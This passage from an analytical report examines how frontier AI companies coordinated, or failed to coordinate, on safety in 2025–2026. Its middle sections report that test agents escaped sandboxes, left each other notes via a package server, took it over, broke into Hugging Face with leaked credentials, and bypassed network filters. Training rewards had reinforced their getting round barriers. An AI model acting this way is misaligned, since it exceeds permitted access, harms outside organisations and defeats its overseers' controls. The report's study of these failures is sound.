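Meta's framework of February 2025 has a similar effect without such a clause. It reserves its strictest category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model no longer meets that standard once a competitor sells one with the same abilities.

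These clauses rest on the reasonable point that a safeguard prevents little harm if attackers can simply use another model. But they could let the least careful developer set the standard. Suppose several companies protect their models at level 10 and a competitor releases one protected at level 4. A company that only had to stay above its riskiest rival could drop to 5, and could drop again if another competitor released a model at level 2. OpenAI's other conditions might prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

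Such clauses could also form part of an agreement, because a developer that offers to keep its safeguards as long as others do has already stated its terms. The agreement would still need a shared definition of comparable safeguards and someone to check that rivals have them. The Forum's work on thresholds could help with the definition, but the Forum doesn't check its members.

On 23 February 2026 the Forum published its brief on adversarial distillation. Anthropic's new policy took effect the next day and dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on published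 safety plans and risk reports. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

That is the fear of holding back alone, and it persisted after two and a half years of Forum membership. The weaker pledge didn't end all restraint, since Anthropic later delayed training its next model and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but each company made its decision on its own.

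### How well companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a list of criteria and scored 16 companies, including later signatories, on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting trained models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Because the method counts only public evidence, a company with excellent but secret security would also score zero. Outsiders therefore can't check whether companies kept this promise, and the low average doesn't establish how many broke it.

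A second study, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed twelve of the frameworks that followed the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Sharing good practice, the Forum's main job, could therefore have raised its members' scores considerably, but only to about half of the maximum. The most common omissions included a stated limit on acceptable risk and a capability threshold for pausing development, both of which could reduce a company's sales or slow it down.

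### Common standards alongside weaker promises

The Forum says it played a key role in pioneering safety frameworks, but the dates support only part of this claim. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published their frameworks before the Forum released its first brief on the subject in November 2024. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs afterwards, in early 2025. The Forum may have helped them, though they had also just promised in Seoul to produce frameworks.

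Comparing members with outsiders provides somewhat stronger evidence that the Forum had an effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published safety policies by December 2025, including all six Forum members. Only four of the other ten original Seoul signatories were on the list (Cohere, G42, Naver and xAI). However, the members are larger on average, and the Forum requires them to disclose how they evaluate and reduce risks, so the difference could come from which companies joined.

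Meserole's best argument is that the Forum began this work before models became good at hacking, so companies and officials had methods and contacts ready when they needed them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes several components that its members' frameworks now share, including capability thresholds, tests for whether a model has reached them, and extra safeguards if it has. This common vocabulary would save time in any talks on a release norm. It could also help legislators, who can bind companies that would never join the Forum.

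There is much less evidence that membership leads companies to accept limits together. In September 2026 four members signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, but so did two non-members, xAI and Nvidia, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. Later that year governments and companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, in which developers agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, OpenAI and Anthropic signed but Google and Meta did not. The Forum's members did not act as a group in either case.

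It would be unfair to blame the Forum for not stopping its members from loosening their policies, because they never gave it the power to. It may not lobby and can't check or penalise anyone, so it has little to offer a company afraid of falling behind. The members could have given it those powers after the security incidents of 2026. Instead, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a separate standards authority, although Meserole had told Congress in June that building on existing information-sharing channels would be faster than setting up new institutions.

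## Two incident responses in 2026: agent break-ins and weaknesses in cryptography

Frontier developers had two urgent reasons to warn each other in 2026. From about April, AI agents that several companies were testing escaped their test environments, and some entered the computer systems of outside organisations. Later in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies mostly dealt with the break-ins separately, but OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement about the cryptography and withheld the same information.

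### How OpenAI's agents got out

The best-documented break-in began as a routine OpenAI test of how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and use security holes. OpenAI ran the models as agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off the safeguards that protect its commercial products. The agents could still reach a server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's incident report of 26 August, they used this server to leave each other notes, found flaws in it that gave them access to the internet, and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's own systems, looking for material that would help them with the test.

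OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. On 8 May an agent tried to break through the package server to get files that it needed for a spreadsheet task but couldn't reach. Another agent had to rebuild a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, so the training reinforced getting round barriers. Other developers also train agents with rewards and had good reason to want this warning. But a full warning would have revealed how OpenAI designs its training tasks, which companies don't usually share with competitors.

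### Who knew what, and when

The dates for OpenAI in the table come from OpenAI's incident report, except for the Australian case, where the source is Fladgate. The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

| What happened | When | When the developer noticed | First outsiders known to have a warning | When it became public |
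|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models entered three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents reached the internet from a test environment | By 26 May | About 26 May | None known | August |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June | Unclear | Unclear | 23 September |
| OpenAI agents took over the package server | 26 June to 4 July | 27 June, and more fully on 5 July | The server software's maker, 6 July | August |
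| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Everyone, through Hugging Face's post of 16 July, which did not identify OpenAI | 21 July |

Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Google confirmed a containment failure by September, though Fladgate does not say whether its model reached a live outside system.

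An OpenAI team noticed agents on the internet about 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the on-call staff decided the test could continue. After the package server failed on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken control of it, then shut it down and rebuilt it. But the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how the agents were communicating. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

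OpenAI could hardly have sent its rivals a full warning in early July, because the people who would have sent it did not have all the facts. OpenAI had signed the Forum's information-sharing agreement the year before, but a member can't use it to warn others about a danger it hasn't recognised.

The first warning that clearly worked came from the victim, Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same event.

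There is no public evidence that OpenAI warned rival developers before its public disclosure on 21 July. It may have warned them privately, since exchanges under the Forum's agreement are confidential. But Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were publicly asking for more details three days later, so any private warning probably lacked detail or didn't reach everyone who wanted it.

News of the flaw in the package server spread much faster. OpenAI reported it on 6 July, a day after finding the damage, to JFrog, the company that makes the software. JFrog could then protect all its customers, including any rival developers. Security researchers have worked this way for decades and know whom to tell about a software flaw, but there is no equivalent place to report that a model has learned to look for ways out.

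*OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) also reports that the agents did much of their work inside Hugging Face within 13 hours. A warning that spent two days with the company's lawyers would have come too late. Rivals would have needed to hear about the signs in May or June, before anyone knew of harm outside the company, when a report would have seemed least urgent.

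Anthropic might have been able to warn OpenAI even earlier, since its own cases go back to April. If its staff noticed them within days, they could have told OpenAI weeks before OpenAI's agents first reached the internet. But if they found the cases only by searching old records in July, they had nothing to share until then.

All four companies did have a more general warning about this kind of failure weeks before OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June. In May METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a report on the risks of agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR their most capable internal models and a lot of private information. The report listed 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping from sandboxes (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR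 urges independent root-cause investigations*).

Unlike a list of past incidents, a shared rule could specify when to stop a test. It could, for instance, require developers to halt any test in which an agent reaches the internet without permission and to tell each other within a day. OpenAI has since adopted part of this for itself. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, its staff will get an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and work will stop automatically if nobody resolves it. OpenAI's new procedure for these incidents also covers notifying affected parties, but the four changes it listed include no duty to notify rivals.

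Anthropic disclosed its cases nine days after OpenAI did, and Meta followed within weeks. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted them to check their records, and it made their smaller incidents less embarrassing to admit. But by late August, 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI demanding details, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena. Companies that find similar problems next year will know this and may be less willing to report first.

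### What tests between rivals would have missed

The 2025 cross-tests covered only commercial models, as did the deal OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in 2026. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was for internal research and never meant for release, so Anthropic could not have tested it under either arrangement.

Even tests of the same model in a commercial setting might have missed the problem. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into infrastructure during a hacking test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's software and instructions. If a model does this in 10% of runs with safeguards off, a developer that runs 500 tests would see it about 50 times. If the rate falls to 0.1% in the commercial setting, a rival that runs 500 tests has a 61% chance of never seeing it, and might then honestly report that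 the model was safe.

Rivals would therefore have to test unreleased models with the safeguards off to catch this kind of failure, and contain those tests better than OpenAI did. That would be a much larger concession than API access. An outside evaluator might be easier to accept, and one embedded in the company could have seen the alarm of 27 June.

### The reviews by METR and Redwood Research

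OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to study how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

METR also disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI wrote that they were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions online, while METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the program that scored them worked. Other developers would want to know who is right before they change their own tests, because hiding the solutions better would help a lot if OpenAI is right but much less if METR is.

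OpenAI set the terms of the review. It let three researchers into its offices for only a few days in July and August, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. It also asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported. That excluded the warnings of May and June, which only OpenAI's own report covers and which would have been the most useful part for a rival wanting to know what to watch for. In late July, METR had called for much broader access after serious incidents, including permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

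The reviewers also had trouble with the AI models they used to help analyse the records. These were similar to the models involved in the incident and often accepted the agents' explanations. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous". Any joint body that monitors agents at this scale will need AI to read the records, so it would have the same problem. Members could lend each other models, since another company's model might be less likely to accept the agents' explanations, but nobody seems to have tried this on a similar incident.

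### Separate pauses

OpenAI stopped the most work. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model behind the break-in and of the models derived from it. In August it paused some reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It also delayed GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

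On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused again, halting other training and tests of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Associated Press linked this pause to a different problem, agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

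On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and that the company had to balance persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. The company gave up less than it would have by withdrawing a flagship, because GPT-6.1 was an update to a model that had been on sale for less than a month, and OpenAI kept selling the older version. By 1 December, Gray Swan had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6.1.

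There is no sign that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on any of these pauses, or that either made a pause depend on what the other did. The timing suggests that they decided separately. In both July and September, OpenAI stopped work within about five days of discovering a failure of its own, and its condition for resuming in September concerned its own safeguards. Anthropic made Claude Haiku 5.5 generally available nine days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so it didn't hold back its products to match. Companies worried about competition law might not disclose a private understanding, but the recorded events can be explained without one.

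Several other pressures could account for the pauses. State officials were investigating OpenAI, and the White House had planned a meeting with AI leaders for the day after the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer whose agents are breaking into its own servers also has selfish reasons to stop. Anthropic could therefore learn little from the pauses about whether OpenAI would hold back a safe and profitable model as part of an agreement. It also had to take OpenAI's word that training had stopped.

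These pauses might still make an agreement easier, because the companies now have some idea of how much they lost by going a few weeks without certain kinds of training. Before that summer they could only guess. If they lost less than they had feared, a future promise to pause when an agent escapes would seem less burdensome, but neither company has published a figure.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in cryptography

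Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone finds a faster way to solve one of these problems, no software patch can make it as hard as it was before, so everyone who relies on that problem has to switch to a different method.

The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found are of this kind. In a joint statement that both published (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say they promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government. They also say the weaknesses don't affect the government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods that are designed to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. The statement doesn't specify which methods are affected or whether both companies found the same weaknesses.

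The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects US government communications, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to do AI cryptography research only in tightly defined teams that coordinate with it, according to the Financial Times, as relayed in HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The New York Times described it simply as a request to suspend the research.

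Most of the public announcements came within a week:

- On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. This was separate from the findings it withheld.
- On 2 December, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods, and said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. It also joined two other agencies in saying that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Eight technology companies backed the call the same day.
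- On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic issued their joint statement.

The two companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Even the dates could help a competitor or a foreign government. If a lab revealed that a particular model had found a weakness in two weeks, anyone with a similar model would know that the search was worth trying and roughly how much computing time to set aside.

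They also promised to strengthen the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They rescheduled the upgrade of their own systems from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. For comparison, a presidential order of June 2026 gives important federal systems until the end of 2030 for one part of the change and the end of 2031 for another (TagTeam's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto*). Outsiders can check the upgrade on the companies' websites, because anyone who connects to a site can see which encryption methods it supports, but they can't check it on the companies' internal networks.

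Withholding a finding keeps it secret only temporarily. As a made-up example, if three other groups each had a 5% chance a month of independently finding the same weakness, the chance that at least one would succeed over the seven months to the end of June 2027 would be about 66%. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, so others may well do so too. Withholding a finding is useful mainly if banks, governments and websites upgrade in the meantime.

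### Why withholding was easier than pausing

A company that reports an escaped agent admits a failure, but neither company was to blame for the cryptographic weaknesses, which had always existed in the mathematics. Reporting them also advertised how capable the unreleased models were while both companies were preparing to sell shares.

OpenAI and Anthropic also had little to gain by publishing first. The first to publish would win scientific credit but expose its own and its customers' systems before they had been upgraded. In the repeated game described earlier, the profit from defecting alone would be close to or below the profit from cooperating. Each company would also see immediately if the other published, so neither needs inspectors to catch a violation. Such a promise can survive strong competition, but it is weak evidence of whether the same companies would keep a promise to delay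 a valuable model.

The NSA's request to restrict the research was the most demanding, and the companies don't seem to have accepted it in full. Restricting the research could slow their work on mathematics, where both compete. In their statement, they defend testing models for cryptographic ability and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The news agency AFP took this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The companies may have confined the work to small teams, since they say they restricted access to the findings. But they publicly agreed only to keep results quiet, not to do less research.

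Goldwasser's argument also counts against the wider slowdown that Amodei and Altman had both supported in September. The statement adds that "American labs are not the only research labs", and a company could make the same objection to a compute limit.

Government involvement made the cryptography response easier to organise. Each company could report to officials without showing its findings to a competitor, and officials could then advise both on what to disclose and when. Neither company had to ask the other to withhold findings, a request that might have raised questions under competition law. Anthropic also knew that officials could compel companies to act, because export controls had briefly forced it to suspend Claude Fable 5 that summer. In the agent incidents, there was no government body that OpenAI clearly had to report to.

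The companies' silence is a narrow release norm because it covers only one set of discoveries. The statement doesn't specify who will decide about the next finding or how long the silence will last. Cryptographers told Fortune that the attack Anthropic published on 30 November would need computing resources far beyond anything realistic, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Judging by this case, Anthropic seems to publish results that are far from practical use and withhold more dangerous ones. Other companies could adopt that as a rule, but they would have to agree on who judges the danger.

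### Whether earlier joint work helped

OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models in 2025 and belonged to the same Forum, so their staff probably knew whom to call. Their statement could be an early sign that cooperation on testing carries over to other issues, but several facts suggest that they didn't need the earlier work to make it.

*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) lists eight companies that backed the government's call on 2 December: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Five of the Forum's six members are on the list, and Apple, Cloudflare and Oracle joined without being members. Meta, the sixth member, is absent, but this is weak evidence because it may have had nothing to disclose or may not have been invited.

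Only OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that ran the cross-tests, signed the narrower joint statement of 5 December. This overlap is weaker evidence of the tests' influence than it seems, because they are also the only companies publicly known to have found the weaknesses and so were the obvious ones to write the statement. According to Axios, as reported by ČT24, the statement was an attempt to calm fears and coordinate messaging about cybersecurity. Two companies with the same awkward news would have reason to do that even if they had never worked together.

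Researchers also did not need an AI evaluation body to invent a disclosure process, because it was already normal practice to tell those who can fix a problem before telling the public. OpenAI did this in July when it reported the flaw in the package server to JFrog, and the response to the cryptographic weaknesses followed the same practice on a larger scale.

The most useful evidence would be the order in which the companies contacted each other and the government. Earlier joint work would deserve much of the credit if researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic first shared their findings, through the Forum or through people they had met during the cross-tests, and then went to the government together. It would deserve little if each company went to the government alone and officials brought them together. The statement says only that they found the weaknesses separately and that "we" reported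 them, which is consistent with either sequence.

A third company that made a similar discovery but had no history of joint testing could provide a better test. The NSA said that several AI companies had disclosed details to the government but did not name them, so one of them may fit this description. If that company published early or refused to coordinate, this would support carry-over, whereas keeping quiet on the same terms as OpenAI and Anthropic would count against it.

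## The call to slow down together and the planned standards authority

While developers dealt with the break-ins of summer 2026, people in the industry began publicly asking for ways to slow it down. By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all supported some kind of slowdown, and three of those companies were planning a joint standards body. A shared limit on compute or release would have been the obvious next step.

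### From Hassabis's proposal to Amodei's essay

In July, Demis Hassabis proposed an American organisation that would check the most capable AI models before their public release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. He thought industry should provide most of the money, because the organisation would need top researchers and enough computing power for large-scale tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

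On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. The signers wrote that every company and country faced pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of automated AI development.

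Some coverage, such as CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), made the letter sound stronger than it was. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers, 1,224 by his count, wanted mechanisms for future coordination and were not yet asking anyone to change pace. The letter's wording supports him. Someone could sign it because they wanted the industry to be able to slow down, while opposing a slowdown that year.

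The day after the letter came out, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same obstacle as in the repeated game above, that no lab could risk slowing down alone. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, writing that no lab had solved alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

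On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which linked to Pachocki's post. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

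He also explained that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive or attack anyone coherently, so researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. Current models do show these faults, and he thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of embedded evaluators lasting access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
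2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The limits in the second step would be a hard agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which adds a check. Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support, which is why a possible antitrust waiver is now part of the debate.

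### What the other chief executives accepted

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from public use. Zuckerberg thought developers already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace.

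Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed the plan. Altman's specific promise matched the one step that Anthropic was already taking. Musk's version would be a release norm but would do little about Amodei's first concern, because developers could still use withheld models internally to build better ones.

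Musk also proposed in September that competing labs test one another's models before release. That would require much more trust than the 2025 cross-tests, which covered only models already on sale. Testers would also have a reason to report doubtful faults as serious ones if, for example, a failed test delayed a rival's model by three months and their own company gained $300 million in sales during that time. The threat of equally harsh treatment in return might keep testers honest, but it might also lead both sides to pass each other's models too easily. A neutral evaluator would avoid both problems. There is no sign that xAI has tested a rival's model, or let a rival test its own, since Musk made the proposal.

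### Where the talks came from

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal. The three companies' talks began before Amodei published his essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

The Hugging Face break-in is harder to rule out as the cause. The working group has been meeting since July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were the attackers. If the group first met before then, Google and Anthropic could hardly have been reacting to OpenAI's failure, but nobody has published the date of the first meeting.

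The employees' concern about the pace of development seems to predate OpenAI's disclosure. Their letter came out one week after the disclosure, and the organisers probably needed longer than that to agree on a text and collect more than 1,100 names across rival companies. The letter is also about AI that automates AI research, whereas the break-in involved agents escaping from a test. The break-in may have given an existing worry more force.

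Earlier joint work is a weaker explanation. The three companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and two of them had tested each other's models, so their staff had contacts and some shared vocabulary. But if the Forum's work had led to the new body, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would probably be among the planners too. Neither of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down, faster progress and a security failure, came from joint testing between rivals.

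Commercial position could also explain which companies lined up behind the call. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argues that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. Leading companies lose less than others from rules that keep everyone roughly in place. The most plausible account is that earlier cooperation made the talks easier to arrange, but the companies held them out of fear and self-interest.

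### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies tentatively plan to call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan's summary of the reports, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They then went ahead without it and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). By early December, none of the three had announced a launch.

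All three tasks add checks. The testing standard would become a release norm only if the authority could also make a developer delay a release after a bad result. Whether it could depends on its enforcement powers, which nobody has set out.

FINRA, the model for the planned standards authority, gets its power from the law. Almost every American firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to it, so a firm that leaves must give up most of its business. FINRA can demand documents and testimony from its members, and it can fine, suspend or expel them. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, partly for giving customers misleading information.

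The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules, and firms can appeal FINRA's decisions to the SEC and then to the courts. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the case.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned |
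|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | No law requires it |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
| Government supervisor | SEC | None |
| Coverage | More than 3,000 firms | Three companies planning it |

FINRA has something like a release norm. For many public share offerings, its members can't act as underwriters until FINRA has reviewed the terms and raised no objection. An AI authority with the same power could delay a model's release until it had checked the test results.

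Fines alone would not give it that power. Suppose a developer expects to make an extra $2 billion by releasing a model six months early, even though the model failed its tests. A $57 million fine would take away about 3% of that gain. A broker also has to fear suspension or expulsion, but an AI developer that left a voluntary authority could keep selling its models. The authority's main source of influence would be that a developer who left might lose some customers who wanted a certified product.

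The brokers' history suggests how a voluntary body could become stronger. In the 1930s the industry had a voluntary association with little power. A 1938 law allowed brokers to form a supervised association whose members could refuse outsiders the discounts they gave each other, which gave brokers a commercial reason to join. Congress did not make membership compulsory until 1983. Voluntary cooperation came before binding rules, but legislation gave the association its power. A government could start similarly with AI, for example by buying models only from developers that the authority had certified.

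### Arguments about an industry that regulates itself

Supporters of a voluntary body mostly argue that it could act faster than legislation and draw on developers' expertise. Amodei wrote that laws can take time while AI is advancing very quickly, so companies should set standards together alongside work on legislation. He expected this to go better if permanent embedded evaluators could verify what each company did (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Hassabis's point about talent and computing power supports a similar conclusion because the developers already have both.

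Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write the rules and whose interests they would protect. Cohere competes with these labs, so it has an interest in the answer too, but the concern is reasonable. If certifying a model cost $20 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue, while one with $200 million would spend 10%. The authority could reduce this disadvantage for smaller companies by basing fees on revenue and giving those companies a vote on its standards.

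In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares. A slower race would suit a company in that position. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

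That phrase is awkward for both Amodei and critics. An agreement that lets the leaders keep their lead is unfair to the companies behind them, but the leaders have less reason to break it. A slowdown that took away their advantage, as a much stricter regulator might want, would need outside enforcement from the first day.

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. Others objected to the warnings that had prompted the plan. Trump dismissed them as "hoaxes". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that a compute limit would restrict, called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and said they had no basis in science.

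### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The promise of embedded evaluators led to the clearest change in developers' practices. Shortly before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. METR responded on 14 October with a proposal that developers allow private staff interviews and prompt publication, and be open about redactions. The next day, Anthropic said that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

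METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). Unlike banks, however, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own examiners, which experts told Reuters was a concern.

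Anthropic built up to this level of access gradually. METR had reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year before it got desks and computers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at an earlier stage. It has published a pilot review of one risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next, but it still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. This is a kind of carry-over, with small tasks leading to larger ones, but METR and SecureBio don't compete with Anthropic, so it doesn't risk losing customers to them by trusting them too much.

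METR can't see Anthropic's customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The reported exclusions don't include records of computing use, so METR might be able to see how much compute Anthropic uses. If so, it could in principle tell other developers whether Anthropic had kept to a compute limit without revealing the figures. METR also signed an agreement with OpenAI in November, so one neutral organisation may soon know enough about two rivals to check a promise between them. Neither company could do this by testing the other's finished models. However, the companies have made no such promise, and an evaluator who finds a dangerous model can publish a warning but can't stop its release.

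Competition may have helped this practice spread. In his November essay, Amodei described how Anthropic uses its reputation to influence other companies. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls this "a cool dynamic" but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic has to race towards more powerful AI to have this influence, which encourages others to race too. The method seems best suited to practices that lose a developer few sales. A developer that held back its best model for six months might attract some careful recruits and lose others who wanted to work on the most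 capable system.

### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board. The leaders of two Forum members, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, came to the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

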